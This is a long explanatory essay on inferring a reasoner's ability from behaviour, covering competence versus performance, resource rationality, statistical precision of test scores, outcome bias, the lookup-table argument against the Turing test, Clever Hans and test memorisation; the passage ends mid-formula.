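# Judging how well a reasoner thinks from its behaviour alone

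## What does judging a reasoner involve beyond scoring its answers?

Judging a reasoner from its behaviour means working out how well a person, an animal or a machine thinks from what it does, without seeing the process behind it. Teachers do this when they mark examinations, comparative psychologists do it with crows and octopuses, and engineers do it with programs too complicated for anyone to follow line by line. The evaluator (whoever draws the inference) can use the reasoner's choices, statements and delays as well as its answers. The evaluator usually wants to know how the reasoner would do with other questions on other days.

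A reasoner nearly always has more questions than it can think through, so judging it also involves judging its resource management, meaning how it divides its time, attention and computation among those questions and when it decides to stop. A count of right answers leaves out how it made that division, and no single answer can show whether it manages its resources well.

### Competence, performance and opacity

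Much of the later discussion rests on the distinction between competence and performance that Noam Chomsky drew in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). He argued that a theory of language should describe a native speaker's competence, which a review essay in Inference glosses as "what he knows and not what he says". Performance is what the speaker actually says, including hesitations and lapses of memory. Psychologists and philosophers have since applied the terms well beyond language. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) defines them in the usual modern way, with competence as the internal knowledge behind a capacity and performance as the observable behaviour of a system exercising it. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to machines that match people on many tasks but fail in ways no person would,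 and asked when such failures reflect a deep difference in capacity and when they are only superficial. A reasoner can fail despite being competent, because of some constraint on the occasion, or succeed without being competent.

For reasoners in general, competence is the stable underlying ability, and performance is what the reasoner does on a given task, which depends on its competence and on everything else the task demands. Chomsky set aside limits of memory and shifts of attention as irrelevant to what a speaker knows. An evaluator of resource management cannot set them aside, because how the reasoner handles those limits is the competence under study. A settled habit of spending an hour on trifles is therefore part of competence, while the effects of a bad night's sleep still belong to performance.

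A reasoner is opaque when the evaluator cannot inspect the process behind its answers. *AI Evaluation* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) separates white-box evaluation, which derives a program's results from its code, from black-box evaluation, which relies on behaviour alone. With white-box evaluation, an analyst can establish that an algorithm plays noughts and crosses optimally. This becomes difficult or impossible as systems grow more complex and less predictable, so a program can be opaque even to someone who has a full copy of it.

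### Thinking at a cost

An exam candidate has to choose which questions to think about, how long to think about each, and when to stop, which may mean leaving a blank. Machines face similar choices. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) describes an automated mail sorter that reads a postcode and sends the letter to a bin. It can go on analysing the handwriting, commit to a bin, or reject the letter. If it is still analysing one letter when the next arrives, it jams.

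Their paper examines what it would mean for such a system to think well, starting with the flaws in older answers. A perfectly rational agent takes the best action at every instant, but working out the best action takes time, so no such agent exists outside trivial settings. A weaker standard requires only that the agent eventually reach the choice that would have been right when it started. A chess program could meet this standard while taking 10<sup>50</sup> times too long to move. It would lose on time, but someone who scored only its moves would give it full marks. Another standard would require the agent to find the best amount of thinking for each decision, but finding that amount also takes thinking and is often harder than solving the original problem.

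Russell and Subramanian's way out is to assess whole programs instead of single decisions. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program that its machine could run would do better, on average, across the environments it faces. In symbols, the best program is

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} \sum_{E} p(E)\, V(l, M, E),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that machine $M$ can run, $p(E)$ is the probability of environment $E$, and $V$ is the value of what happens when the program runs there. Some program always meets this standard, because the comparison includes only programs that the machine can run.

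An example from the paper shows how far this can depart from picking the best answerer. Three decision procedures produce answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, and take two, five and seven seconds respectively. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds, and an unfinished procedure scores nothing. Run alone, the seven-second procedure meets the deadline 30% of the time, so its expected score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The five-second procedure meets it half the time, so its expected score is 0.25. Running all three from shortest to longest also gives 0.25. If the agent knows that it has eight seconds, the seven-second procedure is the best choice, with a score of 0.7.

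*Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) applies the same idea to human psychology, calling it resource rationality. The worth of a way of thinking is the expected utility of its result minus the utility the person could expect from saving the same time and mental resources for later questions. On their account, evolution, development and learning have mostly found the best trade-off beforehand, so people don't have to calculate it in their heads. The solution is often a simple rule of thumb. Lieder and Griffiths also relax the standard for a reasoner with limited experience. It may never have encountered the environment's real odds, so it should do as well as possible given its information about the environment.

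A reasoner can think too much by this measure. In some experiments, people make judgments, for example about whether more dots are drifting left or right, and earn points for both speed and accuracy. Researchers can calculate how much evidence people should gather before answering to score best. Lieder and Griffiths report that people gather more than that. An evaluator who treated long deliberation as a sign of care would misjudge them.

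The two theories, put together, give the quantity an evaluator is trying to estimate. Call the reasoner's standing way of dealing with problems its policy, $\pi$. Then

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in M} p(\mu)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[R(\pi,\mu)] - \mathbb{E}[C(\pi,\mu)]\big).$$

For each problem $\mu$ in the range $M$, the formula subtracts the average cost of thinking, $C$, from what the policy earns on average, $R$. It weights the difference by how often the problem comes up, then adds up the results. Without the cost term, this is the average-case performance that Hernández-Orallo gives as a common way of scoring AI systems.

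A good policy will therefore sometimes give a wrong answer. Suppose a check would catch an error one time in a hundred, and the time and effort it takes are worth more than a hundredth of what the error would lose. The better policy skips the check and is occasionally wrong. Such an error, by itself, is no reason to think worse of the policy.

Lieder and Griffiths offer resource rationality as a method for building models of the mind, and say explicitly that it is not a new norm for assessing people's judgements. They add that it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. An evaluator who marks a reasoner down for wasting thought therefore goes further than they do, and has to defend assumptions about which mental operations the reasoner had available and how much time or effort each one took.

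### Three questions in ten minutes

Suppose an exam has three questions, worth 1, 1 and 8 points, and a ten-minute limit. Each 1-point question takes four minutes to solve, and the 8-point question takes nine. Ada guesses at both 1-point questions, gets them wrong, and solves the 8-point question. Ben solves both 1-point questions and has two minutes left, too little to solve the third.

| | Right answers | Points | Minutes used |
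|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Ben | 2 | 2 | 10 |

Ben gave twice as many right answers as Ada, but Ada earned four times as many points. Both used the whole ten minutes, so thinking time doesn't affect the comparison. Ada hardly tried the small questions, so her result doesn't suggest that she is weak at them. Whether an evaluator can treat mistakes like hers as positive evidence of attention well spent is a separate problem. Ada's lead depends on how many points each question carries. Hernández-Orallo warns that when one problem carries scores up to 1 and another up to 10,000, the second will dominate any total. That is harmless if both scores are in the same real unit, such as euros, but misleading if the scales are arbitrary choices made in writing the test.

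Ada seems to manage her time better than Ben, but whether she does overall depends on her policy and on the mix of papers. Say that only a fraction $x$ of papers have a valuable last question, and that on the rest all three questions are worth 1 point and take as long as before. If Ada ignores the points and always rushes to the last question, she averages $8x + 1(1-x) = 1 + 7x$ points. Ben, who works in order, always gets 2, so she is ahead only if more than one paper in seven has a valuable last question. If instead she reads the points first and works in order whenever they are equal, she averages $8x + 2(1-x) = 2 + 6x$ and never does worse than Ben. The evaluator can't tell which policy she follows from the one paper they saw, because both lead to the same behaviour on it.

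### Which range of questions?

The evaluator of Ada's paper doesn't know which range of papers to average over or which policy her conduct that day was an instance of. Epistemologists have met both problems in the debate over reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) describes a woman named Smith who looks out of her window and comes to believe there is a maple tree near the house. The particular chain of events in her eyes and brain happens only once, so it has no success rate. Only a type of process has one, and this chain belongs to endlessly many types. It is a case of vision, which is fairly reliable, and of judging a tree by the look of maple leaves, which is more reliable. It is also a case of identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is generally unreliable, though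 the obstruction here is a pane of glass. Until reliabilists specify which type counts, they can't judge whether Smith's belief is justified. Conee and Feldman point out that reliabilists must also specify the situations in which that type has to succeed.

Conee and Feldman thought the prospects of a solution to the generality problem were "worse than bleak". Reliabilists have kept trying, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) surveys their attempts. Jack Lyons proposes using psychology to identify the relevant type of process, which he takes to be the full algorithm that the mind ran, together with conditions such as lighting and the spread of attention. Whatever its merits as epistemology, this proposal doesn't help someone judging an opaque reasoner, because they don't have access to the algorithm.

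Alvin Goldman's reply suits that position better. Henry watches his friend Geraldine shoot baskets at her gym and sees more than 80 per cent of her shots go in. He could not describe her technique in any detail, yet he seems entitled to conclude that she has one and that it is fairly reliable. This seems right, and we often judge people this way in everyday life. But Henry's figure covers only the shots Geraldine takes at her gym, with roughly the same technique each time. It does not show how she would shoot in a match with a defender in front of her. If he wants to know that, the question of the range arises again.

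Averaging over every possible problem also does not remove the need to choose a distribution of problems. The "no free lunch" theorems in computer science show that, under certain assumptions about how problems are distributed, no method beats any other on average across all of them. Hernández-Orallo reasonably objects that these assumptions do not fit the real world, where a problem and its exact opposite are not equally likely to occur. But his objection relies on replacing the uniform distribution with a more plausible one, so the evaluator still has to choose a distribution.

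A reliabilist needs to find the one type of process that settles whether Smith's belief is justified, but an evaluator can choose a range of problems to suit its purpose. A school that wants to know how Ada will do on its own papers can use those papers as the range, and a firm that wants to hire her can use the work it would give her. The two may reach different verdicts without either being mistaken, provided each states its range and fixes it before seeing the results. Conee and Feldman compare choosing afterwards to explaining every horse race by saying that "the suitable type" of horse won, and then looking at the winners to decide what is suitable.

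### Tasks and abilities

How wide the range should be depends on what the verdict is for. Hernández-Orallo calls an evaluation task-oriented when it measures how well a system does a specified job, and ability-oriented when it measures a property that lets the system do well across many jobs, including ones it has never met. Such an ability is necessary for good performance but not sufficient. Driving, for example, requires spatial ability and other things too. An evaluator can simply administer a test, but an ability is a construct, so somebody has to define it and find exercises that require it.

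A reasoner's test score can differ greatly from how well it thinks. In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe wrote a program of under a thousand lines that took a dozen IQ tests and averaged about 96, close to the human mean of 100. It recognised certain kinds of question, which they had seen in advance, and applied a ready-made method to each. The score was genuine, but Sanghi and Dowe themselves said that the program was not intelligent.

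Hernández-Orallo recommends task-oriented evaluation for specialised systems and ability-oriented evaluation for general ones. In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) think this division is too neat, because many specialised systems work among people and other machines in changing conditions, where even a narrow job takes general abilities. They ask that success be reliable across varied conditions and not coincidental, which rules out lucky successes and memorised answers.

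Judging how a reasoner manages its resources requires ability-oriented evaluation even when its job is narrow, because managing resources means matching effort to questions that differ in value and difficulty. Hernández-Orallo makes a related point that every problem in a contest between planning programs calls for planning, so the contest cannot show whether a program would detect when planning was needed. Similarly, a test that sets one question at a time, with ample time for each, may measure skill at the questions very well but cannot measure how the reasoner would have divided its time among them.

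We can judge an opaque reasoner's ability only from its outward behaviour. This includes which questions it gets right, gets wrong or leaves blank. It also includes the reasoner's claims, such as how sure it is of an answer or how it says it got there. Signs of attention also count as evidence, including where it looks, what information it asks for and how long it takes to answer.

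## How much can a handful of answers show, and how many are needed?

People often have to judge each other from very few answers. Each answer is weak evidence, because a competent person can slip and an ignorant one can guess right. We also learn little when someone gets an easy question right or a hard one wrong, because most people would have done the same.

### Predicting fourteen answers from one

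Mercier, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Who knows what?*, studied how well people draw conclusions from a single answer. They began by reanalysing an earlier experiment with 848 participants in the United States. Each participant read that an imaginary quiz-taker had correctly answered one of fifteen trivia questions about the solar system, American history or superheroes. The participant then predicted, yes or no, whether the quiz-taker had got each of the other fourteen right, and did the same for four more quiz-takers. Afterwards the participants took the quiz themselves, so the researchers could compare the predictions with how often people who got one question right also got another right.

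Over 630 pairs of questions, the true frequencies accounted for 75% of the variation in the participants' average predictions. The figure was 83% in a new experiment with 772 participants, where some of the quiz-takers had got the known question wrong. However, the known answer doesn't explain all of this accuracy, because participants could also tell which questions were hard. Their average estimates of difficulty correlated at 0.95 with the true difficulties. Someone who ignored the known answer and predicted success on the easy questions would also have matched the true frequencies to some extent.

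To find out how participants used the known answer, Mercier and colleagues compared three models. The one that fitted best uses Bayesian inference, which means starting from a prior expectation and revising it according to how probable the evidence would be under each possibility:

$$p(\theta \mid \beta, S) \propto p(S \mid \beta, \theta)\, p(\theta).$$

$\theta$ is the quiz-taker's competence, $\beta$ is the difficulty of the question, and $S$ indicates whether the answer was right. The prior, $p(\theta)$, is a bell curve, so most people have near-average competence. The chance of a right answer rises smoothly as competence increases relative to difficulty, which allows for slips and lucky guesses.

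The other two models are rules of thumb. One assumes that anyone who gets a question right is at least as competent as the question is difficult, and treats every level above that as equally likely. The other places the person's competence a fixed distance above the question's difficulty after a right answer, and the same distance below it after a wrong one. In the 772-person experiment, the Bayesian model explained 89% of the variation in average predictions, and the rules of thumb explained 36% and 56%. The Bayesian model still fitted much better after a statistical penalty for its extra adjustable parameters. Mercier and colleagues don't claim that people do the exact calculation in their heads.

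Even an ideal observer would learn only a modest amount from one answer. In the model, with the parameter values the researchers settled on after these two experiments, a right answer to a question that half of all people get right raises the person's chance on another equally hard question from 50% to about 69%. If 95% of people get the question right, a right answer raises the estimate of competence by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, while a wrong answer lowers it by about one and a half standard deviations. The model describes what observers expect, so these figures are only a rough guide to real quiz-takers.

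An observer who can ask another question should therefore choose it carefully. In a third experiment, 296 participants saw one answer and picked which of six further questions would tell them most about the quiz-taker. According to the Bayesian model, the best choice is usually a question that the quiz-taker has about an even chance of getting right, because either result would be informative. Participants showed only a moderate preference for the more informative questions. After a quiz-taker failed a very easy question about the planets, the most popular choice was the easiest question available, naming the only liveable planet in the solar system. A slightly harder question would have been more informative, according to the model.

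A simple rule of asking a harder question after a success and an easier one after a failure predicted participants' choices slightly better than the Bayesian model did. The researchers devised this rule after seeing the data, and it doesn't account for their finding that participants chose harder questions when the known question was itself hard, as they should if they were revising an estimate of competence.

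Knowing facts differs from having a skill, so Mercier, de Lanerolle and colleagues repeated the trivia test with mental arithmetic in *Inferring Arithmetic Skill from Speed and Accuracy*. Their 224 participants saw whether someone had solved one problem within 30 seconds and predicted that person's results on fourteen others. The true frequencies accounted for 74% of the variation in average predictions, almost the same as for trivia. Even participants in the bottom 30% at arithmetic predicted well.

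In a second arithmetic experiment, with 354 participants, the observers also learned whether the person had worked under a 20-second or a 40-second limit. The shorter limit was a weak sign of skill, because among real quiz-takers who solved a given problem, those who had only 20 seconds did somewhat better on other problems. The observers' predictions did not reliably reflect this. The researchers suggest that such a small difference would rarely change a yes-or-no prediction. The task may also have masked the effect, because observers predicted success under the same limit as the known answer. An observer who inferred more skill from a 20-second success also had to allow for the person having only 20 seconds on the new problems.

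### Rewarding luck

People can let the result of a decision affect how they rate its quality, even when they know luck was involved and the result adds nothing relevant. This is called outcome bias. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 undergraduates to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students knew the odds and everything else relevant that the physician knew, but they gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Baron and Hershey afterwards asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, although those seven had also shown the bias.

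The same thing happened with gambles, where students could hardly suspect that the decision-maker knew more than they did. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated a man who turned down a sure $200 for an 80% chance of $300 at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the sure $200 instead, they rated him lower if he later found out that he would have won the gamble. The medical experiment had only twenty students, but when Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated it with 692 people, outcomes again changed the ratings (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023).

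The bias seems weaker when people rate the decision-maker instead of the decision. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, students also rated each physician's competence from 0 to 100. The physician with the better outcome got the higher average rating in five of six pairs of cases, but the gap was under 3 points in all but one pair.

Some observers are much more prone than others to judge by outcome. In *Outcome or Strategy?*, Kryven, Ullman and colleagues (2016) showed people animations of a mouse searching a maze for food and asked them to rate its intelligence from 1 to 5. Some mice searched efficiently but were unlucky, because the food was in one of the last places they looked. Twelve people tested in a laboratory rated efficient mice almost the same whether they were lucky (4.7) or unlucky (4.6). Of 30 people tested online, 19 also judged by strategy, but a smaller group gave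 efficient mice 4.9 when they were lucky and 3.3 when they were not. In three later maze experiments, reported in *Plans or Outcomes* (Kryven, Ullman and colleagues, 2021), participants used both the plan and the outcome, and the weight they gave to each correlated with their own capacity for cognitive reflection.

Evaluators should still consider outcomes. Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome is legitimate evidence when the observer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. If a patient dies and we don't know what the odds were, we can reasonably suspect that they were poor and that the physician should have seen this. Baron and Hershey suggest that people learn the generally useful habit of judging decisions by their outcomes, then apply it where they already know the odds. The trivia participants were right to count a success as evidence, because they had no other information about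 the quiz-taker.

Someone evaluating an opaque reasoner is usually in the same position as the trivia participants. In *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior*, Bigelow and Ullman (2025) showed 598 people pairs of maze-solving programs together with their code, and found that people considered both the algorithm and the performance. Without the code, an evaluator has to rely on results, and needs enough of them for luck to average out.

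### What eight out of ten rules out

Suppose a reasoner gets 8 of 10 questions right. Its true success rate is the share it would get right over the whole range of questions that the evaluator cares about. That might be 80%, but a reasoner with a true rate of 60% or 90% could easily get the same score. A confidence interval collects the rates that fit the score reasonably well. The version that the statistician Edwin Wilson proposed in 1927 keeps every rate $p$ for which

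$$|\hat p - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed share and $n$ is the number of questions. The square root is the typical distance between the observed share and the true rate. In a bell curve, 95% of cases lie within 1.96 of these distances from the centre. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in $p$, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

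$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

| Score | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% |
| 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 800 of 1,000 | 77% to 82% |

If evaluators calculate 95% confidence intervals for many tests, about 95% of those intervals will contain the true rate of correct answers. The interval for a score of 8 out of 10 includes 50%, so that score is compatible with a reasoner that gets half of all such questions wrong. The interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so halving its width takes about four times as many.

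Comparing two similar reasoners takes far more questions than identifying a very poor one. If their true accuracies are 80% and 75%, each has to answer about 1,100 questions to give the evaluator a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Fewer are normally enough if both answer the same questions, because both tend to get the hard ones wrong.

### Choosing questions of the right difficulty

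A percentage also depends on how hard the questions were. Item response theory, which many testing organisations use to score examinations, deals with this by modelling each answer separately. Its simplest formula comes from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, and the model of the trivia participants used a close relative of it. The probability of a right answer is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}},$$

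where $\theta$ is the reasoner's ability and $\beta$ is the question's difficulty. Both are on the same scale, and only the gap between them matters. A reasoner has a 50% chance on a question that exactly matches its ability, a 73% chance on one that is one unit easier, and a 95% chance on one that is three units easier. An evaluator who knows the difficulties can therefore compare reasoners that took different tests.

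The formula also shows how much each question is worth. An answer helps to pin down ability to the extent that its probability changes as we vary $\theta$. If the answer is right, the logarithm of its probability changes at the rate $1-P$. If it is wrong, the rate is $-P$. Squaring these rates and averaging them over the two possible answers gives the question's information:

$$I = P(1-P)^2 + (1-P)P^2 = P(1-P).$$

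This is largest when $P$ is one half. A well-matched question gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A question three units too easy gives 0.953 × 0.047, or about 0.045, so it takes five or six of these to replace one matched question. A question three units too hard is equally uninformative. The trivia participants who looked for a question with an uncertain answer were following the same principle.

If the answers are independent, their information adds up, and the standard error of the estimated ability (roughly, the typical size of its error) is

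$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i P_i(1-P_i)}}.$$

Twenty-five matched questions give total information of 25 × 0.25 = 6.25, so the standard error is 1/√6.25 = 0.4 units. A hundred give 25, which lowers the standard error to 0.2. If both tests estimate the reasoner's ability as equal to a certain question's difficulty, the 95% interval for its chance of answering that question correctly runs from about 31% to 69% after 25 matched questions, and from about 40% to 60% after 100. With questions that are three units too easy, the evaluator needs about 138 to get the same precision as with 25 matched ones.

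An evaluator can't match questions to an ability they haven't measured yet. Adaptive tests address this by matching each question to the latest estimate. On a fixed test, it is safer to include a range of difficulties. If every question is too easy and the reasoner gets them all right, the Rasch formula gives no finite estimate, because a higher ability always fits a perfect score better. A prior like the trivia participants' solves this by making extreme abilities unlikely.

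The Rasch formula doesn't account for guessing, which gives a one-in-four chance of being right on a four-option question. It also treats ability as a single number, though other models include several abilities.

### Clusters and lucky winners

These calculations assume that someone can mark the answers correctly, which isn't always possible, and that the questions are a fair sample of the range the evaluator cares about. The researchers could treat difficulty and competence as unrelated in the trivia experiments because they assigned the known questions at random. If quiz-takers had chosen their own questions, the more confident ones might have picked harder ones, and a simple count of right answers would have understated their knowledge. The calculations also assume that the reasoner's performance stays stable during the test. If a student tires halfway through, or a company updates its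 program between questions, the score averages two different levels of performance.

Another assumption is that the answers are independent once we know the reasoner's ability. They often aren't. Suppose a reading test has 100 questions, five on each of 20 passages. A reasoner that misunderstands a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong, so the later answers on that passage add less than the first one did. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of answers by

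$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of questions in each cluster and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers in the same cluster. With $\rho = 0.3$, the divisor is 2.2, and the 100 answers are worth only about 45 independent ones. The interval for a score of 80% widens from 71%–87% to about 66%–89%. If each passage were all or nothing, there would be only 20 independent results, and the interval would run from 58% to 92%.

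Clustering is an especially serious problem for judging resource management. An exam with a hundred questions and one time limit gives a hundred answers, but it shows the candidate dividing up time only once. If Ada divides her time well in eight of ten such exams, the interval for her success rate is 49% to 94%, even though she has answered a thousand questions.

When an evaluator picks the best of many reasoners by their scores, the winner's score tends to overstate its ability, because luck helps determine who wins. Suppose 100 reasoners each answer ten true-or-false questions by tossing a coin. Each has about a 1.1% chance of getting at least nine right, but the chance that at least one of them does so is about 66%. The Wilson interval for 9 out of 10 is 60% to 98%, which excludes the winner's true rate of 50%. The interval would have been sound if the evaluator had chosen that reasoner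 before the test.

An evaluator can correct for this by using what they know about the whole group. If the reasoners' true rates vary around 50% with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, the best estimate of the true rate for one that scored 9 out of 10 is about 63%. The trivia participants seem to have made a similar correction. When Mercier and colleagues replaced the bell-shaped prior in their model with one that treated every level of competence as equally likely, the model fitted the participants' predictions less well.

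If the evaluator doesn't know how much the group varies, they can give the winner new questions and ignore the score that got it chosen. A reasoner that answers 100 new true-or-false questions by tossing a coin will usually get between 40 and 60 right.

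## When does success show the ability it seems to show?

A reasoner that scored well by luck is unlikely to keep doing so on new questions. But new questions may not expose a reasoner that uses a shortcut, meaning a way of getting answers right without the ability being tested. If a shortcut works on every question of a certain kind, asking more questions of that kind won't help an evaluator tell it from the ability.

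### A table of every conversation

Philosophers have imagined an extreme case of this problem, a machine that looks up everything it says. It would pass the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) traces the idea to Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, who wrote in 1956 that a machine with a stored response to every possible input would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking but would not match our usual idea of thinking.

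Block turned the idea into a full argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He first addressed the problem that human judges can be fooled. Joseph Weizenbaum had written a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and replying with a stock question. His secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore replaced the judge's verdict with a stricter standard, the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including remarks that nobody happens to make. He then argued that even this standard was inadequate.

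1. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite.
2. A large team could in principle list all the conversations in which one party's replies are sensible.
3. A machine could store the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the judge answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on.
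4. This machine can reply sensibly to anything for an hour.
5. It has "the intelligence of a toaster".
6. So the capacity to reply sensibly to anything is not sufficient for intelligence.

Block rejects the objection to step 5 that any programmed machine's intelligence is really its programmers' intelligence. He argues that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would work out its own answers. By contrast, if the table machine makes a clever pun, one of its programmers had already thought of that pun for that exact conversation. He compares the table machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but we can't judge his own chess from them. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process behind it, a view he calls psychologism.

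### How large the table would be

Block knew that his machine would be enormous. He supposed that there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, which makes 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations. Storing only one reply to each possible line of questioning would take fewer entries, but fifty questions in the hour would still require 10<sup>750</sup>. The size didn't trouble him, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a counterexample to such a claim only has to be conceivable.

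Shieber accepts that the machine is conceivable. His reply concerns what a judge may conclude about reasoners that could exist. Physicists have argued that the information in any region of space has an upper limit that depends on the region's surface area, and from their work Shieber takes a figure of about 10<sup>120</sup> bits for the whole universe. (Block had suggested that infinitely divisible matter might hold an unlimited table. According to Shieber, the limit applies however finely matter divides.)

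We can work out how much questioning would exhaust that storage. A line of questioning has $n$ bits of unpredictability if guessing it is as hard as guessing $n$ tosses of a fair coin. There are then $2^n$ equally likely lines of questioning, and the table needs at least one bit for each. It can cover them all only if

$$2^n \le 10^{120}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \le 120 \times \log_2 10 \approx 399.$$

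English has about one bit of unpredictability per character, because the preceding text usually makes the next character easy to guess. That is roughly five bits per word, so 400 bits is about 80 words of questions, which take 24 seconds to say at 200 words a minute. Block's guess of 10<sup>15</sup> sentences gives a similar answer, since eight freely chosen sentences would produce 10<sup>120</sup> combinations. Each bit beyond the limit halves the share of questioning that the table can cover, so with four more words, or 20 bits, the largest possible table would cover about one line of questioning in a million.

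The result hardly depends on the exact physics. Shieber's cruder first estimate of the universe's capacity, 10<sup>200</sup> bits, raises the limit to about 670 bits, or 140 words. Even if the true capacity were 10<sup>1200</sup> bits, the judge would need only about 800 words.

A single good conversation doesn't show that a machine could have handled others, because it could have stored that one in very little space. Shieber addresses this problem with a sampling argument. A machine that can reply sensibly to no more than half of all possible lines of questioning has less than about a 1 in 500 chance of managing at least 75 of 100 random ones. A machine that does manage 75 can therefore very probably reply sensibly to more than half of them all, and no table could hold enough replies to do that once the conversations are long enough.

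Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, tightened the limit by considering how long signals take to travel. With one bit in every smallest meaningful volume of space, a table as big as the universe could cover about 37 seconds of speech, but even light would take billions of years to bring back a reply. A machine small enough to answer in time could cover about 27 seconds. One with a radius of one mile and a trillion bits in each cubic centimetre would cover less than six seconds.

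A machine that passes a long enough test of this kind must therefore compress conversations, using one rule or procedure for many of them, rather than look up each one whole. Shieber's reply doesn't show which procedure the machine uses, and he says that some other objection to the Turing test might succeed. Sanghi and Dowe's program for IQ tests was also compact, and they did not think it intelligent. Block suggested combining a much smaller table with tricks like Weizenbaum's, to do only as well as an ordinary, easily bored person. McDermott, in *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014), argues that the table in the thought experiment must be exhaustive and not depend on vaguely imagined tricks. That keeps the philosophical argument clear, but evaluators have to consider the tricks because real machines can use them.

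A relay needs even less storage. Shieber gives a six-line program that takes part in two Turing tests at once and passes each judge's messages to the other, so each judge is talking to an intelligent person. No question, however unpredictable, would expose the relay, so an evaluator has to cut the machine off from outside help.

The storage argument also fails when the questions are predictable. Suppose a judge always draws from a known list of 1,000 questions, each of which makes sense by itself. The machine needs to store only 1,000 answers, whatever order the questions come in. Shieber describes a related problem with demonstrations in which the questioner keeps to topics that the program handles well. The transcript looks impressive to outsiders, who can't tell that the questioner avoided everything else.

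### The horse that could add

In the early twentieth century a horse named Hans became famous in Germany for answering arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. A scientific commission asked the psychologist Oskar Pfungst to investigate. Most of his experiments compared trials in which the examiner knew the answer with trials in which the examiner did not (Skeptical Inquirer, 2013).

Amusing Planet's *Clever Hans* (2020) quotes Pfungst's description of one test. The horse's owner, Mr von Osten, whispered a number in Hans's ear, Pfungst whispered another, and they asked Hans to add the two. Each man knew only his own number, so only Hans could know the sum. They repeated each test immediately, this time knowing the answer. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right when they didn't know it. The Wilson interval for that score is 3% to 25%, so even at the top of that range he would get three in four sums wrong.

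Hans also did worse when the questioner stood farther away than usual, and he got almost nothing right when he couldn't see the questioner, according to FutureLearn. Pfungst began to watch the questioners. While Hans tapped, their breathing, posture and expression showed growing tension, which disappeared when he reached the right number. They didn't know they were doing this. Hans could get any sum right by stopping when they relaxed.

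Harder sums would not have exposed him, because the questioner relaxes at the right number whether the sum is hard or easy. The whispering test exposed him because it changed what the questioner knew, which the shortcut depended on, and left the arithmetic as it was. An evaluator can test other reasoners the same way, by thinking of a possible shortcut and changing something that the shortcut needs and the ability doesn't, while keeping the demand on the ability fixed. If the score collapses, the reasoner was probably relying on the shortcut. If the score stays high, that is evidence against that shortcut, though the reasoner may be using another one that nobody has thought of.

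The comparison is more informative the closer the evaluator comes to changing only one thing. In the whispering test, Pfungst and von Osten knew the answer in one condition and not in the other, but Hans had to add two numbers in both. Moving the questioner farther away is weaker evidence by itself, because a horse that could add might have trouble hearing the question. The whispering test also ruled out many shortcuts at once. When nobody present knew the answer, nobody could reveal it, so Pfungst didn't need to know whether Hans was watching a face, a hat or a hand.

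The same method helps with Ada, whose one exam paper couldn't show whether she reads the points first or always rushes to the last question. The evaluator can find out by moving the 8-point question to the front and keeping the points, difficulty and time limit the same. Ada will start with that question if she reads the points, or with a 1-point question if she always goes to the end. She might also be choosing the longest question, so the evaluator should vary length separately from points.

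### Memorised questions

A reasoner that has seen a test before may remember the answers. This is a particular worry with language models, because developers train them on huge collections of text that may include published tests and their solutions. A model could then score well on a mathematics test without being able to do the mathematics.

Evaluators can check for this by altering the questions. They might change the numbers in a problem so that a remembered answer is wrong but the same reasoning still gives the right one. A simple model shows how to interpret the result. Suppose the reasoner has memorised a share $m$ of the published questions, always gets those right, and gets a share $a$ of the others right by working them out. Its score on the published test is

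$$s = m + (1-m)\,a, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = \frac{s-a}{1-a}.$$

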